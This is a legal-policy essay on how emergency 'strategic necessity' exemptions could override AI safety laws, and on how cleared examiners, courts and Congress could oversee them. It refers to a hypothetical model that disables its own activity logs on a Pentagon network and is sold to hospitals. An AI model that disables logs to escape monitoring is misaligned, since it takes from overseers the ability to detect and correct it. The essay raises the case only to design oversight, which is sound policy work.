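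A competitor may have the clearest financial injury. If one developer can skip three weeks of testing that its rival must complete, the rival could lose customers. The Supreme Court recognized this kind of harm in 1970, when it let data-processing companies challenge a decision allowing banks to compete with them. The rival would also have to show that its interests are at least arguably among those the safety law protects. That may be harder under a law written to prevent disasters than under one that regulates a market.

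The rival may prefer to ask for its own waiver. It might also want contracts with the officials it would be suing, and it has seen what happened to Anthropic. A smaller company that doesn't sell to the government would risk less by suing but might struggle to afford the case.

Even a plaintiff with standing needs a law that allows the lawsuit. Most challenges to federal decisions use the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down unlawful or arbitrary actions by agencies. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the Act does not cover the president. Two years later, in *Dalton v. Specter*, it refused to review a president's decision to close a naval shipyard, because a statute had left the choice to him. A waiver signed by a cabinet secretary is therefore usually easier to challenge than one signed by the president, even if the reasons are identical.

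None of these plaintiffs can challenge a waiver they don't know about. A competitor might notice that a rival's model had gone on sale without a test report, but it could not tell whether the rival had a secret waiver, had redacted the report or had broken the law.

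## Oversight by people cleared to see secrets

A judge, inspector or legislator with a security clearance can examine a secret waiver that competitors and researchers have never heard of. The United States and Britain have combined secrecy with independent oversight for decades in trials, surveillance and nuclear weapons production. They have had more difficulty giving the overseers enough power and keeping them in office.

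| Overseer | What it can see | The most it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Judge in an American criminal trial | Secrets the defendant wants to use | Dismiss the charges |
| US surveillance court | Secret applications and surveillance rules | Refuse permission |
| British judge, with a special advocate | Evidence hidden from one party | Decide the case |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Nuclear weapons sites and their records | Make recommendations that the energy secretary must answer |
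| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records | Investigate and report |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programs | Advise and report |
| Intelligence committees of Congress | Reports of covert action | Press for a law or a cut in funding |

### Secret evidence in American trials

In 1970 the telephone company ITT, which had large investments in Chile, worked with the CIA against the presidential candidate Salvador Allende. Prosecutors later accused two ITT executives, Robert Berrellez and Edward Gerrity, of lying to a Senate subcommittee about it. Because ITT had worked with the CIA, the defense could threaten to reveal secrets at trial, a tactic known as graymail, so the Justice Department dropped both cases in 1979.

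Congress responded with the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980. Defendants must say before the trial which secrets they expect to reveal, and the judge decides, in a closed hearing if necessary, which of those secrets are relevant. The government can then offer an unclassified summary or admit the fact a secret would prove. The judge must accept this substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability" to mount a defense. If no substitute is good enough and the attorney general still objects to disclosure, the judge can dismiss the charges or rule against the government on the disputed point.

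The Act has not eliminated graymail. In 1989 a judge dismissed charges against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief accused of lying about the Iran-Contra affair, because the attorney general would not release evidence Fernandez needed for his defense. But the attorney general had to take responsibility for withholding the evidence, and a judge had already decided that it mattered.

The Act covers only criminal cases, where the government loses if it insists on secrecy. When the government invokes the state secrets privilege in a civil case, the injured person usually loses. Congress could extend the Act's procedure to lawsuits against AI developers, but after *Fazaga* it would need to say explicitly that the procedure replaces the privilege. The government should also pay the damages if the Pentagon withholds evidence a developer needs for its defense, since it would be unfair to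 make the developer pay.

### The surveillance court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to review requests to spy on foreign agents in the United States. The chief justice chooses its 11 members from sitting federal judges. These judges have life tenure, so a president cannot fire them for refusing a request. Usually only the government's lawyers appear before them.

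The court also reviews the rules for a large program that targets foreigners abroad without a separate order for each person. Patel (2025) reports in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* that the program had nearly 300,000 targets in 2024. In 2011 Judge John Bates found that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year and that part of the program was unconstitutional. The agency then changed its procedures.

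Bates also complained that the government had misdescribed a major program for the third time in less than three years. The court hears only the government's side, so it depends on the government to tell the truth. From 2006 the court approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which the public learned about in 2013 when Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court, which heard from both sides, held that the law had never authorized the program.

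Congress changed the court's procedures that year. Judges can now appoint outside lawyers with clearances to argue against the government, and officials must review the court's significant opinions for declassification. Patel credits the published opinions with showing how some surveillance works and whether agencies have followed the rules.

### Closed hearings in Britain

British judges can decide a civil claim using evidence that one side never sees. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the government can ask a court for a closed hearing. If the court agrees, the claimant and the claimant's own lawyers leave the room. A special advocate, a barrister with a security clearance, stays to represent the claimant's interests.

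Special advocates can test the government's evidence and argue that more of it should be public. They can speak freely with the claimant before reading the secret material, but afterward they need the court's permission.

Critics of closed hearings object mainly to that restriction. Suppose the government says a man met a terrorist in Leeds on a particular day. If he never learns the date, he can't tell his advocate that he was in the hospital that day. Special advocates have called the system inherently unfair. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements, must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates. The rule does not apply to every civil case.

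Special advocates have caught serious mistakes. In 2006, an advocate acting in two terrorism cases noticed that the government had given incompatible accounts of the same false passport. If each case had had a different advocate, they would probably have missed the contradiction.

A closed hearing might work better for the driver in the earlier example, who was hit by a military drone running a commercial AI model. She has no alibi to offer and knows nothing about the drone's software, so excluding her would hurt her case less. Her advocate would need a cleared engineer to interpret the flight logs. She might still lose without learning why, but a judge would have decided whether the model was defective, which an American court might never do.

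### The nuclear safety board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is the closest existing model for an AI examiner, because its engineers inspect dangerous technology inside a secret program. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), the government shielded nuclear weapons plants from independent oversight during the Cold War to maximize production, and workers and nearby communities suffered serious harm. Congress created the board in 1988 to oversee these sites, which the civil nuclear regulator does not license.

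GAO, Congress's audit agency, reports in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) that the board oversees about 100 facilities at 10 sites and has about 110 staff. Its inspectors work full time at five of the sites, and it publishes their weekly reports. By law, the board does not oversee the safety of the weapons themselves, but it is entitled to any information about weapons that it needs to oversee the facilities.

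The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board cannot fine anyone or close a plant. It makes public recommendations to the energy secretary, who must answer in writing but can reject them. The final decision therefore rests with an official whom the law describes as both "operator and regulator" of the sites (Sosson 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*).

Its advice has still changed how the sites work. After a 1995 recommendation, the department adopted a common safety system that requires contractors to identify hazards and controls before starting a job. A 2009 recommendation led to earthquake and fire protections at the Los Alamos plutonium building. In 2024 the board told the department to strengthen its rules for moving radioactive material around its sites, after finding that Los Alamos had not analyzed accidents such as a truck driving off a cliff.

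The board no longer has enough members to use its main power. It should have five members and needs three for a quorum. Its chair left in January 2025, and a second departure that October left Patricia Lee as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Staff can still inspect, but GAO says the board cannot issue formal recommendations or hold hearings without a quorum. In November 2026 the Arms Control Association said the White House had still not nominated enough people.

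The board has also lost access to information. The law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. In July 2025 the board told Congress that the department had denied it nothing in the previous six months (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2025). A year later the board reported eight explicit denials in six months and the worst access problems in its history (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

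Several of the denials followed a department memorandum of March 10, 2026. In it, the department told local managers to withhold draft safety rules and to send headquarters any request they thought might exceed the board's authority. The department argued that the board is an advisory body with no authority over non-nuclear buildings, and that the department must protect the president's confidential deliberations.

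The department is right about the non-nuclear buildings, but its broader claim is weak. In an April letter, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) pointed out that the secretary can refuse access only to a person who lacks a clearance or doesn't need the information for their work. The department claimed similar control over access in 2018, and Congress changed the law to reject the claim.

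The missing information concerns serious hazards. The board could not finish reviewing electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where a stray current could reach a nuclear explosive. The department also granted two Pantex projects permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety requirements, then refused to show the board the supporting technical reviews because the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes." At the Nevada site, the board was still struggling to get full access in late November (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*).

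Everyone involved in these disputes could lawfully handle secrets. The board's problem is that it can tell Congress about a refusal but has no quick way to overcome it.

### Inspectors general and the privacy board

Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. They have broad access to their agency's files and report to both its head and Congress. The defense secretary can block an investigation for national security reasons but must explain the decision to Congress.

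Inspectors can find errors that a court misses. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to the surveillance court to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The judges had approved all four applications, relying on what the FBI told them. The inspector general could check the applications against the FBI's own files.

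In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general, because Trump could give notice and fire them again. The Senate confirmed several oversight nominees in August 2026, but some will lead agencies that the administration has downsized or otherwise weakened, according to *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* (Newhouse, 2026).

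The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and reviews counterterrorism programs, including secret ones. In 2014 it reported that the NSA's collection of phone records lacked a sound legal basis. It had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to an investigation. Although the board could only advise, it helped to stop this secret program, which Congress ended the following year.

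Trump dismissed the privacy board's Democratic members in January 2025, leaving a single Republican. The Record reports that the board could no longer open or close projects, although its staff could continue work it had already approved.

Two of the dismissed members sued, and a judge ruled in their favor in May 2025 (Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025)). The statute does not explicitly bar the president from firing members at will, but the judge reasoned that a nonpartisan expert board could not function if he could. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling in July. The appeal appears to have been undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the board.

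### Telling Congress about covert action

Before the CIA begins a covert action, the president must sign a written finding that the action supports a specific foreign policy goal and is important to national security. The president normally reports the finding to the intelligence committees in advance. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight senior members of Congress, or delay the notice and explain why later.

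The committees cannot veto an operation, and they can scrutinize one only if they know about it. In January 1986 President Reagan signed a finding on secret arms sales to Iran and told the CIA not to inform Congress. Legislators learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. Congress tightened the notification rules in 1991.

Congress has more influence when a power will expire unless Congress renews it. In 2026 senators let a surveillance authority lapse because they distrusted the acting director of national intelligence, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Jay Clayton confirmation as DNI could pave way for extension* (2026).

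### The double black box

A clearance gives an overseer access to a file, but the file may not explain what an AI system did. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this problem the "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. Secrecy hides national security decisions from outsiders, and opaque AI can keep even the officials who made a decision from understanding how they reached it.

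Deeks summarizes her argument in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. If an analyst recommends an air strike, an inspector can read the analyst's reasoning and question the analyst about it. If a model recommends the strike, its developer may not be able to explain why, and it may be unclear whether the developer, the military or the commander is responsible for an error. Legislators may not know that AI was involved, so they may not know what to investigate.

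Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modeled on the covert action rules, that would require reports to Congress and ban AI in nuclear command and control. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with a permanent staff, and a process for agencies to review high-risk tools together. Outside the federal government, she looks to allies, states and technology companies as additional checks.

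Patel, of the Brennan Center for Justice, agrees about the problem but doubts some of the proposed solutions. A covert action is a distinct event that a president can report, whereas an AI system may run in the background all day. Congress would have to decide which uses or failures must be reported, and its staff would need the expertise to understand the reports. The criticism is good, though a duty to report specific failures would partly answer it.

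Patel also doubted that technology companies would restrain the government. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that a company can try, but may face serious consequences. Companies also have little reason to expose their own failures.

### What a cleared AI examiner would need

In the earlier example of the model that switched off its activity logs on a Pentagon network, an independent examiner with a security clearance could investigate both the classified version and the one sold to hospitals and banks.

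The examiner would need access to the models, their instructions and their logs. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers report incidents within 24 hours and that a government agency get documents, extensive access to query the model, and some access to its inner workings. Ortega's plan covers publicly released models, so the examiner's authority would also have to cover classified and internal ones. In this example, the examiner would also need logs that the model could not alter.

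An examiner's access should not depend on the goodwill of the agency it inspects. The nuclear board's experience suggests the examiner should decide what access is necessary and be able to ask a judge to settle a refusal within days. Copies of important logs could go to the examiner automatically, which would make it harder for an official to cut off access quietly.

The examiner's staff would need to be able to run their own tests. About 65 percent of the nuclear board's staff are in technical jobs, and an AI examiner would probably need a similar share. Hiring technical staff would be difficult because developers pay much more and many of the best researchers could not get a clearance. The examiner could let uncleared experts work on the commercial model and reserve cleared staff for the classified version. Federal testers already examine some models before release, but their agencies answer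 to the president.

Protected tenure became much harder to provide on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the reasoning probably covers similar commissions that make binding rules for private parties, sue them or decide cases. An examiner who could order a company to withdraw a model would probably exercise the same kind of power.

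Congress may therefore have to choose between an examiner who can stop a deployment and one whom the president cannot easily fire. It could keep some of each advantage by dividing the job. An examiner within the legislative branch, like the head of GAO, could inspect models and publish findings without answering to the president. The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot give executive power to an official it can remove, so someone else would have to enforce those findings. The attorney general could ask a judge to stop the deployment, but the president could block the case.

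A quorum rule can also let a president halt an examining board's oversight by nominating nobody. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use such rules to limit presidential control, since an agency could not act until the Senate had confirmed enough members. It would be safer to let career staff continue inspections and issue findings while seats are empty.

Someone must be able to act on a dangerous finding. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security compliance regimes and found that weak enforcement made them less effective. The strictest of their governance models for AI includes inspections, security tests in which the government tries to break into developers' systems, and the power to suspend operations. In the example, an order to suspend the commercial model would protect hospitals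 and banks without interrupting the Pentagon's mission.

Stopping the military version is harder to justify, because switching off a system during a battle could lead to deaths. The defense secretary could be allowed to overrule the examiner, but only for a named system and a short period, and would have to send written reasons to the armed services and intelligence committees. The commander would keep the system, and legislators would know that an expert had warned against using it.

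The examiner should also have to publish everything that would not reveal a secret. For example, a notice could warn customers that the commercial model sometimes disables its logs, so that they could protect themselves, without mentioning the Pentagon. The examiner could also publish the number of inspections, unresolved safety failures and refusals of access. The nuclear board reports such refusals to Congress. An agency that wanted to withhold a passage would have to persuade a judge that publishing that specific passage would be dangerous.

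## Writing a safety law that survives a declaration of necessity

An examiner with a security clearance can check a developer's compliance only with duties that are still in force. Legislators writing an AI safety law therefore have to decide how much of it an official may set aside in an emergency, and on what terms.

### The case for a broad exemption

The main argument for a broad exemption is that a rival may gain a decisive lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes and then criticizes the reasoning that if each extra month of speed adds more to national security than oversight does, a government should win the race first and write the rules afterward. A lead could also last, because a country with the best AI for hacking and military planning could use it to hold rivals back, and a model that speeds up the design of its successor could turn a few weeks' advantage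 into a lasting one.

Safety rules that require public reporting may also expose what a model can do. If a developer reported that it had delayed a release because the model could hack into power stations, a hostile government would learn that such a model was possible and which company to steal it from.

The best argument for a broadly worded exemption is that legislators cannot predict every emergency that might leave too little time for a regulator's review, and a detailed exemption might not fit the one that occurs. Suppose foreign hackers are shutting down ports, and a new model can find and repair the weaknesses they are using. If the law requires 30 days of outside tests before delivery, the attack may be over before anyone can use the model.

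### Whether weaker rules make a country safer

Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow development enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Leads in AI have not lasted long. On a public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Methods spread through published research, leaks and employees who change jobs.

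A ranking of released chatbots reveals little about secret models. Even a short lead can be useful, since three months might be long enough to repair a country's most important networks. But if an advantage lasts only months, an exemption with no end date gives up protection long after the advantage is gone. Abiri's evidence therefore supports strict time limits more than it supports rejecting exemptions in general.

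On whether rules slow companies down, Abiri points to American drug regulation, where the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992 set deadlines and paid for more reviewers. A well-funded regulator can work faster, then, but a company with no review to pass would be faster still. Abiri also accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive, as many American banks found after the 2008 financial crisis. But Chinese developers face rules too. The search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months during a mandatory security assessment.

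Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that an army that lowers its safety standards to adopt AI faster may end up with systems that fail in combat or that an enemy can manipulate. Because military systems often build on commercial models, a weakness in one can give attackers a way into the other.

American engineers developed the first formal methods of nuclear risk analysis during an arms race with the Soviet Union. One of them, Chauncey Starr, had worked on the Manhattan Project. He proposed that nuclear power should never expose the public to more than about 100 deaths per million people a year, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought engineers should measure such risks and democratic governments should decide which to accept, but Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies now do both.

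They also doubt that AI has achieved much in war, which looks dated now that AI models have found weaknesses in the mathematics behind internet encryption. But their case for testing has become stronger, because the more a military depends on a model, the more it needs to know when the model will fail. A lead is also worth little if a rival can steal it, and a developer that ignores security rules is easier to steal from.

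### What each reason can justify

The risk of exposing a model's abilities justifies secrecy, but not skipping the tests. A crisis can justify delaying them, so the military could start using a model while testing continues, as long as someone is still required to finish the tests.

Rivalry between countries is harder to deal with because it has no obvious end, so competition with China could justify a permanent exemption. The law should therefore require officials to show that a particular project would miss a particular deadline without it.

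Only a few situations justify dropping a duty altogether. Suppose a safety law forbids developers to train models to attack industrial equipment, and the military wants a model that can cut the power to an enemy's radar stations. Obeying the ban in secret, or a month later, would still stop the project, so an official would have to lift the ban for it. Even then, the law could require the developer to keep the model on isolated computers and let an examiner check that no one had copied it elsewhere.

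### Limits on what an exemption covers

A safety law should exempt particular uses of a model, not whole companies or base models. Otherwise, a developer could free its consumer chatbot from safety tests by selling one copy of the same model to the army. The federal review framework's exemption for open-weight models does not follow this principle, because it applies regardless of how the models are used.

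An exemption for military use alone could be too narrow. Attackers often target civilian networks, so power companies and hospitals may need a new model as urgently as the army does. Officials would also be tempted to call every use military. The exemption could therefore extend to a named group of organizations defending themselves against a named threat.

To lift a safety duty, an official should have to sign a written finding that identifies the model version, its use, the duty and the harm that complying would cause. The finding should also explain why redaction or a faster test would not be enough. These details would make it harder to reuse one justification for a whole industry, as President Trump did with the Clean Air Act exemptions. The signer should be a cabinet secretary, because courts can review a secretary's decision more easily than a president's. The defense secretary will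 usually want the model quickly, so the law could also require a second signature from an official who has no use for the model.

Writing all this down could take a day that the military does not have. American surveillance law allows for emergencies by letting the attorney general approve surveillance immediately and then apply to the court within seven days. An AI law could similarly accept an oral order for 48 hours, as long as someone recorded the time and the reason.

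The law must also define its terms. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the government still had not settled which incidents were serious enough to report. If a phrase like "strategic necessity" were left undefined, officials would decide what it meant when they wanted to use it.

### Notice and substitute duties

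Secret exemptions are hard to challenge, so the official should send the finding to the cleared examiner and the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. If the finding doesn't arrive in time, the exemption should lapse automatically, which would give officials a reason to meet the deadline. Every extra reader increases the risk of a leak, so few people should receive the finding.

The law should replace each duty the exemption lifts with another. Khan recommends that developers who redact their public reports file the full version confidentially with a regulator, and that someone independent settle disputes over the redactions. A developer exempt from publishing could do the same. If it delivered a model before the outside tests, testers with security clearances could examine the model while the military used it.

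*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* notes that the Pentagon already stations staff inside weapons contractors' plants to oversee production instead of waiting for a weapon to misfire. The proposal would similarly place federal examiners inside AI companies. Examiners who already knew the company's models could start testing as soon as an official signed an exemption, but the government would have to hire enough of them.

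A shortage of examiners could make a substitute duty meaningless. Khan identifies this weakness in a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The framework would require government tests before a model's release, but the developer could release the model anyway if the testers missed their deadline. A safer rule would let the military keep using a model when the tests run late, but forbid the developer to supply it to anyone else.

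### Expiry and court review

The exemption could end after 60 days unless Congress passes a law to extend it. This would prevent a president from renewing it alone for decades. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) calls for stricter limits on emergency powers in general. According to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026), Somin and the legal scholar Joshua Braver propose short expiration periods, approval by Congress and closer judicial review.

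Congress might fail to extend a necessary exemption because of an unrelated dispute. The law should therefore guarantee a prompt vote in both chambers and bar filibusters, so that a minority of senators cannot block the vote. If the exemption lapses, the developer should have to complete the missing tests, but the military should not have to switch off a system in the middle of an operation.

Officials could also evade an exemption's end date by issuing a new exemption. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists an emergency, declared over uranium from Russian nuclear weapons, that expired in 2013. President Obama had declared another emergency a year earlier that protected the same property. An AI law should forbid a new exemption based on the same facts.

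A judge should be able to read the finding in private and decide whether the evidence supports it. Diamond (2026) argues in *One Emergency After Another* that judges should examine suspicious uses of emergency powers more closely, for example by holding hearings on the evidence and checking whether the stated reason is genuine. That could expose an exemption granted as a favor. But hearings take time, and a judge might misunderstand a military danger, so the exemption could stay in force while the case is pending, though not past its normal end date. The law should also specify who may sue, such as competitors and states whose own rules the exemption displaces.

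### Compensation, immunity and later publication

An exemption from safety tests should leave injured people's claims intact. If the missing tests would have caught the fault, the government should pay the damages, because it chose to take the risk. How well a government fund works depends on its rules. Since the 1980s, the United States has used a tax on each dose to fund a program for people injured by routine vaccines. A separate program for emergency treatments has paid only a tiny share of more than 10,000 claims connected with COVID-19. The government should be able to recover the money from any developer that hid a fault, so that developers stay careful.

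The exemption should not excuse anything the developer did before an official approved it. Otherwise, a developer could break the law and then ask a friendly official for protection. A developer that acts on an urgent request could rely on the recorded oral order.

A ban on retroactive exemptions would not stop Congress from passing a new immunity law, as it did for the telephone companies. But the Supreme Court held in *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995) that Congress cannot reopen a final court judgment. A plaintiff who has won a final judgment is therefore much safer than one still awaiting trial, which is another reason for courts to hear these cases quickly.

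The government should publish each finding after a year, unless the examiner agrees that publication would still be dangerous. Officials would know that voters would eventually read their reasons. Publication might reveal what a model could do a year earlier, but that will rarely be much of a secret if rivals catch up as fast as Abiri's figures suggest. Without a deadline, basic questions can go unanswered for months, as they have with the unpublished federal review framework.

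### One declaration under two exemptions

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report dangerous incidents within 15 days, let outsiders test each new model for 30 days before release, and give employees a protected channel for reporting dangers to the government.

A year later, hackers working for a foreign government break into American military networks. A developer has just finished a model that finds and blocks intruders much faster than people can. The defense secretary wants it within five days and declares that strategic necessity requires setting the law aside.

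One version of the law has this exemption: "The secretary may exempt any developer from this Act when national security requires it." The secretary exempts the company, and the military gets the model on day five. Hospitals and banks also get it that day, because the exemption covers everything the company sells.

On day 20, one of the company's engineers notices that the model sometimes mistakes unusual medical equipment for an intruder and cuts it off from the network. The company has no duty to report this, and the law no longer protects the engineer for telling the government. On day 40, a hospital's patient monitors disconnect and a patient suffers brain damage. The exemption lifts only the duties in the Act, so the patient can still sue for negligence. But the patient has no outside tests or incident reports to use as evidence.

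In the limited version, the secretary signs a finding that covers one model on military networks and delays only the outside tests. The examiner and the committees receive the finding on day two. The military still gets the model on day five, and cleared testers start work the same day. The hospital version has to wait for its own tests. When the engineer reports the fault on day 20, the outside testers try the model on a simulated hospital network and confirm it. The company fixes the fault before any hospital buys the model.

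| | One-line exemption | Limited exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Lapses | Stays in force; secret details go to the examiner |
| Incident reports | Lapse | Stay in force; secret reports go to the examiner |
| Outside tests of the military version | Lapse | Cleared testers run them during use |
| Outside tests of the hospital version | Lapse | Required before release |
| Whistleblower channel | Lapses | Stays in force |
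| Injured people's claims | Survive, with less evidence | Survive; the government pays if the delayed tests would have prevented the injury |
| Court review | Possible, but the wording gives a judge little to check | A judge can compare the finding with the evidence |
| End date | None | Day 60, unless Congress extends it |
| Later publication | Not required | After one year, unless still dangerous |

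The military gets the model on the same day under both versions. The limited exemption would not prevent every injury, since the model could disconnect equipment in a military hospital before the testers found the fault. The exemption could also slow the defense if the testers needed computers that the military was using to fight the hackers.

The limits matter even more if the secretary acts in bad faith. Suppose there is no attack, and the secretary wants to help the company beat a competitor to market. The one-line exemption would give the company a month's head start on every product, but the limited one would give it almost no commercial advantage, because the version for hospitals and banks would still have to pass the tests.

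### What a later government can undo

No safety law can bind a later Congress. Legislators can provide that a later law overrides theirs only if it does so explicitly, as they did in the National Emergencies Act of 1976, but a later Congress can repeal that clause too. The clause would mainly prevent accidental overrides. For example, it could stop a court from reading the vague waiver power in H.R. 7688 as permission to suspend AI safety tests.

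The National Emergencies Act also shows how limits on a president can fail. Congress passed it to control emergencies that had continued for decades. Presidents have to renew each emergency every year, and Congress could originally end one by a vote of both chambers, without the president's consent. As Diamond explains, the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) made such votes unconstitutional. Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to end an emergency. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House could not override him.

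*Chadha* took away Congress's main check but left the president's emergency powers in place. An AI law could avoid this outcome by providing that the power to grant exemptions ends if a court strikes down any limit on the exemption.

Presidents now routinely renew national emergencies each year. In November 2025 Trump renewed an emergency over Iran that dates from 1979. In September 2026 he extended the emergency that followed the September 11 attacks for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026). The stated reason was that "the terrorist threat continues," the same words used in President Biden's 2024 renewal (U.S. Code, *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*).

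Presidents have also declared emergencies to keep export control rules in force when Congress let the statute behind them expire. The Brennan Center lists six such declarations between 1983 and 2001. Trump renewed the last of them in August 2025, seven years after Congress passed a permanent export control law.

Requiring a declared emergency is also a weak limit on other powers. Diamond counts nearly 100 legal provisions that a president can use just by declaring an emergency. Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025 and extended it a year later without further explanation. The administration used it to waive limits on investments under the Defense Production Act, even while it was blocking new wind farms. If an AI exemption required only a declared emergency, a president could rely on one of the dozens of emergencies already in force.

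A president may also ignore a law that contains no suitable exemption. The TikTok law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but Trump delayed enforcement several times in 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi sent letters telling Apple, Google and other companies that they had not broken the law by continuing to support the app, and that the Justice Department was giving up any claims against them. An AI law that only the federal government could enforce would be vulnerable to similar letters.

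In April 2026, Diamond thought Congress had almost no chance of limiting emergency powers during Trump's term because Trump would veto the attempt. By November, Somin saw an opportunity to start limiting them. A federal AI law may offer such an opportunity, since the administration wants to displace state AI laws and needs Congress to do it. Legislators could refuse to displace state laws unless the president accepted strict limits on exemptions.

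### Backstops outside one government

State law is the most useful American backstop, because a federal official cannot lift a state duty unless federal law overrides it. But Congress may remove this protection. OpenAI's proposal would copy the main state rules into federal law and then override the state versions. Khan warns that if Congress does this before the federal tests exist, neither system will work until they do.

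A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government stop dangerous releases. Those protections are stronger than most states offer, but with state laws overridden, a single federal exemption could remove all of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to set a federal minimum and let states add stricter rules. That would be safer, because a federal exemption would leave the state rules in place.

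Foreign law can help too, because the EU's AI Act applies to American developers that sell in Europe, whatever the US defense secretary declares. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue for breaking its rules on general-purpose models, so a developer would have a strong reason to keep assessing a model it sold there. But the US government could classify the results and forbid the developer to send them to EU regulators, or the developer could withdraw the model from Europe.

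An exemption from an AI safety law leaves ordinary laws on negligence, fraud and computer crime in force. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs rely on a California computer crime law and argue that the AI's acting autonomously is no defense. Lawsuits like this one usually come after the harm, and the government may be able to block them with the state secrets privilege.

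Insurers could demand safety tests even when the government does not. But they would do so to limit what they might have to pay, so a law that gave developers immunity from liability would remove insurers' reason to ask. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies, and the richest developers may decide they don't need insurance. Congress could require developers to carry it, as it does for nuclear power plants.

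Companies that raise money from the public must also disclose their main risks to investors. Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims." Investors would not learn of an exemption from a warning that general. The rules against misleading investors may be more useful, because a developer that claimed to test every model before release could face a fraud suit if it had secretly stopped. A cautious company could avoid such a suit by making vaguer claims.

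Voluntary commitments are the weakest fallback. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised the White House that they would strengthen their internal controls, accept independent audits and have a board committee review their progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding," but nobody announced a way to enforce it. A developer could abandon its audits during an emergency, and the government might itself be asking the developer to hurry.

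Customers can write some of these promises into contracts. A hospital could refuse to pay for a model until an outside tester has approved it, and an exemption from the safety law would not require the hospital to change its terms.
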